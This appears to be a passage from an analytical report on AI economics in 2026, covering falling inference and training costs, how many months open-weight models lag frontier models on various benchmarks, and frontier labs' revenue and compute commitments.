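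Measuring cost per task can also show a rapid fall in price. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* measured it on 19 unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and its headline rate is equivalent to a 64-fold fall per year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve give rates from 33-fold to 146-fold. The high rate may be partly due to the period studied, which began with models from June 2023.

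The estimated rate also depends on how the trend is fitted. In the post's own example, matching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents a task in 2023 and 0.14 cents two years later, a 430-fold fall, or about 21-fold a year. If the cost had halved every two months, it would have fallen 4,000-fold. That higher rate comes from pooling many score levels, including some that models had only recently reached.

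A five- to tenfold price drop per year is a reasonable central estimate for ordinary tests, but it could be too low for capabilities that only the newest models have. List prices are broadly consistent with this estimate. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of input fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, or about 4-fold a year. The median model also got much better, so the price per token at a fixed level of quality fell even faster.

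Costs were still falling in late 2026 for reasons other than new chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much of this work. But Epoch AI also gives reasons the fall could slow. Below a certain size, models may be unable to work as competent general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall may not carry over to real work.

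### What these rates mean over a few months

Even these rates produce fairly ordinary discounts over a few months. The best open models lag by four months on average. In that time, a price that falls 5-fold a year falls 1.7-fold (5^(4/12) ≈ 1.7), and one that falls 10-fold a year falls 2.2-fold. A job that costs $100 on the day a capability appears would cost between $46 and $58 four months later.

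The price takes 12 months to fall tenfold at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one. It takes 8 months at the 31-fold rate from the top GPQA band and more than four years at the 1.7-fold rate from the bottom band.

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1, a bigger gap than this trend predicts. Over a lag of 64 days, prices would usually fall only 1.3 to 1.5-fold, and even the 31-fold annual rate would give only 1.8-fold, so the lag explains little of the gap. Some of the gap may disappear if Kimi uses more tokens per task, and some may be Anthropic's margin, which Anthropic could cut without any technical advance.

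### Running the best model costs more each year

Customers who always want the best model have instead faced rising costs. On the same three tests, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the price of a fixed capability falls. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the cost of the best score rises tenfold. These trends rest on only five to seven record-holding models per test.

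Part of the apparent progress in AI comes from higher spending. On GPQA, the best-value models' scores improve about half as much per year when the regression holds the price of running the test constant. The effect is smaller for mathematics and software, where Gundlach and colleagues suspect that gains came more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't necessarily make a model more expensive to run.

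Costs also vary widely on newer tests of agents, which work through long tasks on their own. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 such tasks, a full run cost about $285 with Hunyuan hy4, a cheap model, and $30,581 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cost per solved task was $19 for Hunyuan and $838 for Astra, which implies that Hunyuan solved about 15 tasks and Astra about 36. Astra cost 44 times as much per solved task, but it solved some tasks that Hunyuan could not.

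A small lead over close rivals can be expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and development in mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with a score of 0.790 at $89.90 a task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 0.757 for $33. The cheapest model near the top score was therefore GPT-5.5, another American frontier model, and the Chinese follower, GLM-5.2, cost twice as much.

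People disagree about whether this spending is growing out of proportion to the work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the well-known charts of agents completing longer and longer tasks leave out the cost. He found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of work was rising exponentially at the frontier. A reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, compared the cost of AI with the cost of paying a person to do the same task and found that this ratio had not risen from one frontier model to the next. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could manage still doubled about every three months.

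The reply is reassuring about agents, which can cost more simply because they take on bigger jobs. It doesn't explain the result from Gundlach and colleagues, because the cost of the record score on GPQA rose while the questions stayed the same.

The rising cost of testing the most capable models gives frontier labs a research advantage that doesn't depend on secrecy. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the price of running tests already burdens small academic groups. An outside safety researcher who wants to repeat a $30,000 test several times, with variations, needs a large grant or a lab's help. The same work on a model from a few months earlier may be affordable, which gives outsiders another reason to study near-frontier models.

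### Training a model to a fixed level

All these prices are for running a model that already exists. As they fall, more people can use a capability, though a closed model's developer still sets the terms. Lower training costs also let more developers build models with that capability and choose the safeguards themselves.

Estimates of training efficiency are much less certain than those of running costs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that it fell 3-fold a year for pre-training. Later studies that also captured some post-training gave central estimates between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. Ho, who calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that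 the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Nobody has narrowed this down much since. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) gave a range of 3- to 60-fold. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined four estimates into one of about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. His estimate is lower partly because he was estimating the efficiency of running models and gave most weight to the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. He too found that the sources disagree by a factor of ten.

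*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) noted that Epoch AI, Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues had nonetheless reached almost the same answer, 3 or 4-fold a year. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI's figure was for training models and Gundlach and colleagues' figure was for running them.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, distinguished frontier progress, which is the gains that better algorithms bring to the best models, from catch-up progress, which is how much less compute a later developer needs to reach an existing capability level. He found that catch-up progress between 2023 and 2025 was about 16-fold a year using the median across capability levels, and about 60-fold using a weighted average. Catch-up is the better measure of how long a lead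 lasts, because followers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the capability is achievable.

A critic objected that Scher's result depended on two models whose developers had used compute wastefully, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The critic withdrew the objection after Scher excluded both models and got results of 16-fold and 44-fold, but still distrusted the method because its results for single capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. When pressed for a forecast, however, the critic expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in the following year, which Scher also thought quite likely.

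The extreme estimates come from fitting trends to a handful of models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million times. More elaborate statistical methods depend on assumptions about how compute, time and capability are related. Another researcher argued that one such assumption in Ho's work could have made the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

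The source of the gains is also unclear. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in the algorithms could explain so much. Better data, including data from stronger models, probably explains a lot of it. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so a follower's training run can look extremely efficient when another company trained the teacher.

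The other possible explanation is scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor above 20,000. If the trend holds that far, much of the apparent progress comes from a few inventions that help more as training runs grow, rather than from a steady stream of new ones, and developers with the most compute have gained the most.

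Ho finds this plausible, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest figures depend on extrapolating far beyond that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) supports the claim more strongly and treats the usual assumption that new methods help equally at every scale as mistaken. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held the data and model size fixed and found that only about 1.6-fold improvement a year remained.

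A study of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 shows the contrast between old and new capabilities most clearly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the least compute that was enough to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This amount fell 50-fold in about two years among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. But 15% is a modest score, and a model had already reached it by January 2023.

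Among the highest-scoring models on the same test, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, and the best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best model at the start. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the compute used to train frontier models is growing 5-fold a year and the cost 3.5-fold. Reproducing an old capability keeps getting cheaper, but a developer that wants to match the newest one has to keep up with that spending or learn from a developer that has.

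## What cheaper AI does to the leader's advantage and income

Falling costs help the company that spends the most on AI as well as the companies trying to catch up. A method that lets a small developer reproduce last year's best model for a tenth of the price also lets Anthropic or OpenAI train a better model on its existing budget. A lead can therefore survive a steep fall in costs, although its length in months and the income it brings may change considerably.

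### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both effects with one function. A developer invests i dollars in training. The chips on sale at the time turn the money into b operations, and the algorithms known at the time turn the operations into a model with performance p:

b = H(i)

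p = A(b) = A(H(i))

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. In 2017, for example, training a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, so anyone could afford it, but a lab that still had $1,000 to spend could achieve higher accuracy.

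Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a big spender, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with a given capability. As efficiency improves, the big spender gets there first, then the company and eventually the individual. By then the big spender has moved on to capabilities the other two can't afford. If a capability appears suddenly once models pass some threshold, the big spender has it to itself until costs fall further. They expect most dangerous capabilities to reach developers in the same order, which is why they put so much responsibility on the biggest developers.

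This result depends on three simplifying assumptions that the paper later relaxes, and relaxing two of them favours the leader. One is that budgets stay constant, but the leaders have raised theirs faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The other is that every developer benefits equally from better methods, but leading labs keep their best methods secret and some design their own chips.

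The remaining assumption, that developers can use only the models they train themselves, was already false in 2023 and is even less accurate now. A start-up can get a near-frontier model without paying for training by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot paid to train. The cost of training therefore no longer limits who can have these capabilities, although it still limits who can push them forward.

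### Where a lead stops being useful

A leader's advantage shrinks when a task reaches what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, the point where better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget buys almost no improvement. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a device that obeys a fixed list of voice commands and gains little from recognising rare words. At a ceiling, the leader gains nothing from the performance effect, while the access effect still helps others catch up. Steeply diminishing returns also shrink the lead, but more gradually.

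Nobody has found such a ceiling for AI as a whole, but some companies have found one for particular jobs. *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a report on American spending by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives two examples. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, the default for all its engineers. It moved routine work such as reviewing code and summarising documents away from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models, and its AI spending fell by nearly half while its token use kept growing. Lindy, a 25-person start-up whose monthly API bill had overtaken its payroll, replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default in June. It reported costs about 95% lower, the same success rate and slightly slower responses. These are the companies' own figures, but they fit the idea of a practical ceiling, above which a better model isn't worth paying for.

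Leaders can also keep their position after losing their technical advantage. A company that builds its models into products people already use makes switching harder, and it can use early profits to reach economies of scale. In some fields, even a slight edge is worth a lot because customers compete with each other. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of trading and law, where the second-best model may lose to the best one every time.

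These advantages help a safety-focused lab in different ways. Customers who stay because switching is a nuisance can fund safety research as well as any others, but keeping them doesn't let the lab see new dangers before its rivals do.

### How many months a compute advantage buys

The model of Pilz and colleagues gives the order in which developers reach a capability but not the time between them. A few more assumptions turn it into a rough estimate. Suppose the leader trains a model with compute C, and a follower has G times less, or C/G. Each year the follower's algorithms become e times as efficient and its compute grows g-fold. After t years its effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by efficiency, is

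(C / G) × (e × g)ᵗ

The follower catches up with the leader's original model when this equals C, so

lag = ln G / ln(e × g)

If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and efficiency triples each year, a follower whose compute stays constant lags by about 25 months. If the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, the lag falls to about 11 months.

More recent growth figures make it shorter still. Frontier training compute is growing 5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count, and Ho's range for training efficiency ran from 2-fold to 50-fold, with 10-fold as the best guess. Assuming that followers' compute grows as fast as the leaders', a tenfold advantage gives these lags:

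| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with constant compute | Lag with compute growing 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The large uncertainty about efficiency matters less than one might expect, since a 25-fold disagreement about e changes the last column only from 12 months to 5. Extending a lead is also expensive, because a lab with a tenfold advantage would need a hundredfold one to double its lead.

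The lead grows if the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. Suppose the leader's grows 5-fold a year and the follower's 3-fold, while efficiency improves 10-fold for both. The lag then lengthens by a little under two months every year. Nathan Lambert expected something like this. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he calls it surprising that the best closed models have not pulled further away from open ones, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research.

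The observed lags are shorter than the formula gives. The best open models have lagged by about four months on average this year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days. With efficiency improving 10-fold a year and compute 5-fold, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute advantage of only 3.7-fold, and a 64-day lag to about 2-fold.

Faster progress in efficiency can't fully explain how quickly followers catch up. To overcome a tenfold compute advantage in 64 days through efficiency alone, a follower would need algorithms that improved about 100,000-fold a year. Distillation helps by giving the follower some of what the leader's spending produced. The relevant compute advantage may also be less than tenfold, because leaders use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers. A follower that knows which approach worked can skip many of those experiments.

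The measured lag also leaves out the time between when the leader finishes training a model and when it releases it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as they suppose, Claude Fable 5 came out 114 days later. A similar delay for Fable 5.1 would lengthen Kimi's lag from 64 days to almost six months, minus the time Moonshot took between training and release. That is close to the seven months in the table, but a guess about one model is weak evidence that release delays explain the difference between the two measurements.

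Finally, the tests may overstate how good the followers' models are. Lambert thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on test scores than American ones do, and that closed models are generally more robust than open ones with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on tests they chose themselves, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

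### AI that speeds up AI research

In the formula, every developer gets the same gains in efficiency. Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that this could change if AI became good enough to improve chips or algorithms. The biggest spenders could run more and better automated researchers, whose discoveries would make their compute even more efficient. A lead could then widen even if nobody's share of the compute changed.

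Suppose AI doubles the speed of the leader's research, so the leader makes two years' progress on algorithms in one. The leader's efficiency then improves 100-fold a year, while the follower's still improves 10-fold. If the follower began seven months behind with a tenth of the leader's compute, it would be 14 months behind after one year, and the lag would keep growing.

This assumes that the follower doesn't get the same help, which is hard to believe when near-frontier models are cheap. Suppose instead that any developer's research doubles in speed once its models reach a certain level. The follower reaches that level seven months after the leader and then progresses as the leader did, so the lag stays at seven months. But the leader now makes more progress in seven months, so its advantage in effective compute rises from 10-fold to almost 40-fold by the time the follower reaches that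 level. In practice, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could run fewer automated researchers and experiments, so its speed-up would probably be smaller and the lag would grow somewhat.

Evidence that the process has begun comes mostly from Anthropic. In June, the company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor unaided. In November, Anthropic wrote in a new passage of its share-sale prospectus that it expects it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

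In the same document, Anthropic admitted that it had failed in the past to notice large increases in the speed of its research as they happened, and that it might do so again, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also wrote that no existing model had crossed the threshold and that it based its warning on internal estimates and on what it expected from its next models.

There are reasons to discount all this. A lab can write code faster than it can find the compute to test its ideas, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. A prospectus is also partly an advertisement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this one as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company with such a plan has reason to tell investors that self-improving AI is close.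 But it also has legal reasons to be careful about what it tells them, and admitting that it missed earlier speed-ups is not good publicity.

If faster research were already extending the leaders' advantage, the followers' lag should be growing, but Lambert saw no such growth up to mid-2026. This is only weak evidence that the advantage isn't growing, because the first effects would appear in unreleased models, which outsiders can't measure. The 2026 evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up work inside at least one leading lab. It does not establish that the lab is gaining an advantage over its rivals, because they, including those in China, also have capable coding models.

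### Do buyers still pay for the best model?

If cheap models took the sales that pay for frontier training and safety work, a safety-focused lab would have to find the money elsewhere or fall behind. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show little sign of this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The company had taken in $11.6 billion the quarter before, and only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts annualized revenue at about $81 billion, based on October's sales.

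Sales also covered the computing bill. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile, puts compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the quarter, a figure that includes more than the cost of serving customers. That left about $7 billion for everything else. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at well above its usual rates, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

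Buyers pay a premium for Anthropic's models. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that developers use to send requests to many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic's models accounted for 30% of the gateway's tokens and 65% of the spending, at 4.4 times the average price of other providers' tokens. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that in June open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens for less than 4% of the spending. On average, a token from an open-weight model therefore cost about a tenth as much as one from a closed model.

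A survey of American companies found a similar pattern. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, questioned almost 400 people responsible for more than $4 billion of corporate AI spending. 凤凰网 reports that only 4% of companies' spending on models went to open models. Chinese developers received 89% of that 4%, or about 3.6% of the total.

Cheap models are heavily used on the marketplace OpenRouter, but some customers there pay more for other models, even though switching takes almost no effort. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 111 of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, leading for the thirtieth week in a row. Most of the leading models were cheap. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.8 trillion tokens a week and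 Kimi K3.1 Pro at 5 trillion. Opus costs twice as much per token, so at list prices customers were spending very roughly four times as much on it.

### The pressure on prices

Cheap models can reduce a leader's income without taking its customers. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models can set the price of AI without winning market share, because a customer who could switch can ask for a discount. Anthropic's accounts contain some evidence of this. Contract discounts and lower prices on new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts removed about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

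Chinese followers account for only part of that $600 million. OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively, and a lab may lower its own prices simply because its models have become cheaper to run. Anthropic now sells a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, at the same price as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Lower prices can even increase a lab's income if customers respond by using much more AI, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* argues this from Vercel's data for July, when the average price per token fell 13.6%, the number of tokens rose 59% and spending rose 37%.

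More recent data from OpenRouter suggest that the effect is weakening. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between a week in January and one in November, paid use grew 44-fold and the average price fell 83%, so spending grew 7.6-fold. But in the latest four-week comparison, use grew 39% and spending hardly changed. The site's measure of price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. If it fell below 1, lower prices would reduce total spending.

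This figure is only loosely an elasticity. Use also grew because models became more useful, and part of the fall in the average price came from customers moving to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. OpenRouter's customers are probably also more sensitive to price than a bank that buys directly from Anthropic. Still, Vercel's gateway shows the same shift towards cheap models. The share of its tokens that went to open-weight models rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports 56% for August. The average price per token on the gateway fell by another 23% that month.

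A leading lab can lose income to other leading labs more quickly than to cheap followers. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models comparing poorly with its rivals' for a time. He writes that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions seasonal effects and problems with how Fable retains customers' data. Growth of 144% a quarter could hardly have lasted anyway. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, which makes contract-review software and moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

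The premium therefore seems to depend more on being among the best few labs than on being first. Anthropic received most of the spending on Vercel's gateway in a quarter when Mowshowitz thinks it was struggling against OpenAI. A lab a year behind the frontier would have much more trouble, because it would be competing with open models that cost a tenth as much.

### Can the followers afford to keep up?

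Low prices are also a problem for the companies that charge them. Lambert argues that the future of the gap between open and closed models is "more of an economics question" than one of ability. Chinese developers have enough talent and compute to keep pace on established tests, but they need revenue to attract investment for later models. He expects them to have trouble raising money before the American closed labs do, perhaps by the end of 2026, and their models to suffer three to nine months after that.

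Their weak market position gives this some support. A company that publishes its weights lets other firms sell its model, as several did at once with Kimi K3. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found growing use of open models in May but no customer loyalty to the labs behind them. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models when competing seriously costs billions. The clearest exception is the chip maker Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run their own models.

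He also thinks sales help a lab improve its models. Labs increasingly train models on the kind of work people do with agents, so a lab can learn from what goes wrong when many people use its products for real jobs. Claude Code and Codex give Anthropic and OpenAI this advantage, while a developer whose model runs on other companies' servers mostly lacks it. If he is right, the leaders' income and their technical lead reinforce each other.

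The weakness in the argument is that open models don't have to make money for the company that publishes them. Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model in October and, as Patience points out, makes no money directly from it. Amazon followed in December. Companies with large profits from other businesses can do this for years. Lambert himself notes that training a model close to the frontier is cheap compared with running one for the public on a large scale. He expects that if the United States banned open models above some level of compute, another country would eventually train and publish them. Funding trouble in China might leave fewer followers, perhaps further behind, but some would probably remain. His prediction also can't be tested yet, because even a developer that ran short of money this autumn might not release a noticeably weaker model until well into 2027.

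### What the income commits a lab to

The leaders have raised so much money that a fall in sales would not stop them immediately. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) describes the sale as the largest of its kind in history. But investors pay for future profits, so this money also depends indirectly on the premium.

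Anthropic has also committed to spending that only much higher sales could support. Its purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute, came to $900.9 billion in its November filing, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with yearly revenue of $81 billion at October's rate. Anthropic warns in the filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

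The funding premise therefore holds for now, since customers pay enough for frontier models to cover the cost of the compute behind them. But that revenue doesn't necessarily make a lab freer to be careful. It can fund safety research without guaranteeing that the lab will do it, and Anthropic has to pay for most of this compute whether or not it thinks its next model is safe to release. Cheap followers also increase the revenue a lab risks losing by delaying a release, because while it has nothing better to sell, its customers have more time to find out whether a cheaper model is good enough.

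## How many months behind the followers are

Estimates of how long followers take to match a leading model range from two to ten months, mostly because analysts use different tests and count different things as a match.

### How to calculate a lag

If the follower's best score on day t is s, then

lag(t) = t − (first day on which a leading model scored at least s)

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November, has 153.5. Going by these scores, the leaders passed K2.6's level in November, so K2.6 was five months behind at release. But its score is slightly closer to GPT-5's than to Gemini 3 Pro's, so an analyst who measured the lag from the closest match would report more than eight months.

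Until a better follower appears, the lag also grows by a day every day, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's did in November. The average lag over many days is therefore longer than the lag on release day.

Some analysts instead measure the lag at individual scores. They choose levels on a test, say every 5%, and measure the time between the first closed model reaching each level and the first open model doing so. If an open model raises the open record from 30% to 50%, it passes several levels at once, and the lag at 35% may be much longer than the lag at 50%. This method tends to give longer lags, but it is closer to what a lab needs to know to keep a capability out of careless hands, because it measures how long each level stayed exclusive to closed models.

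All these methods measure how long followers took to close past leads, so they can't show how long today's best models will stay ahead.

### Indexes of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its index. It repeated the comparison in May 2026 for the period since January and found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

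For the second estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leading model in at least 5% of those resamples. This threshold favors the followers, and the average lag rose from four months to six when Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher.

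Scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker of 324 open models, picks out the 23 that beat every open model before them. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, the smallest gap on record, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. Raschka's figure of 93 days, or about three months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December is in line with these.

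Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can cover the whole history, because developers train towards each popular test until its scores no longer distinguish between models. They divide the history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading model of each. In the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for that trend, especially since the team chose both the tests and the starting models by judgement.

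Few individuals have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so capabilities seem to reach hobbyists some months after they reach companies that can rent a data centre.

### Public and private tests

Developers can train on a public test's questions, or on close imitations of them. In spring 2026 a team that runs one of the private tests used the clock method on nine public and eight private tests, and collected about 110 data points. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

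Some of that difference may be an artefact. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the "private" tests, which could have made closed models appear to reach a given score sooner. Outside companies often host the open models for private tests, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. The tests also tend to cover more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. Claude Opus 4.7, also a closed model, made the first decisions about which data points to keep, although the researchers overruled some of them. However, the researchers suspect that developers train for the style of private tests too, and that the gap is even wider on real work.

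The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), came to a similar figure by another route. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests covering cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated models like students sitting an exam, each with an ability θ, and tasks like questions, each with a difficulty δ. The chance that model i solves task j is then

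p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using a scale on which 200 more points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore eight months behind the frontier.

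DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a public science test (90% to 91%), but trailed it on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language (44% to 60%).

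GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern two months later. Z.ai placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but scored 42% on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

Training for the test is probably part of the explanation, but PortBench is also harder. When every good model scores over 90%, as on GPQA Diamond, the scores are too close together to show much of a lead. Either way, open models are likely to be further behind on unusual software projects than the general indexes suggest, and six to eight months is a better guess than three or four. Another unusual test, of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, showed a lag of about seven months in September, according to Epoch AI, although it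 used only 60 photographs.

Testers can also underestimate an open model by failing to elicit its best performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. To guard against faulty hosting, CAISI ran the model on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. A better prompt might narrow the PortBench gap, but closing it would require a much larger improvement than the one in mathematics.

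### Cybersecurity

For safety, the lag in a dangerous capability matters more than the average lag across many harmless ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed study of such a lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. AISI rated 18 as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro was comparable to Claude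 Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put its lag at five months to more than eight.

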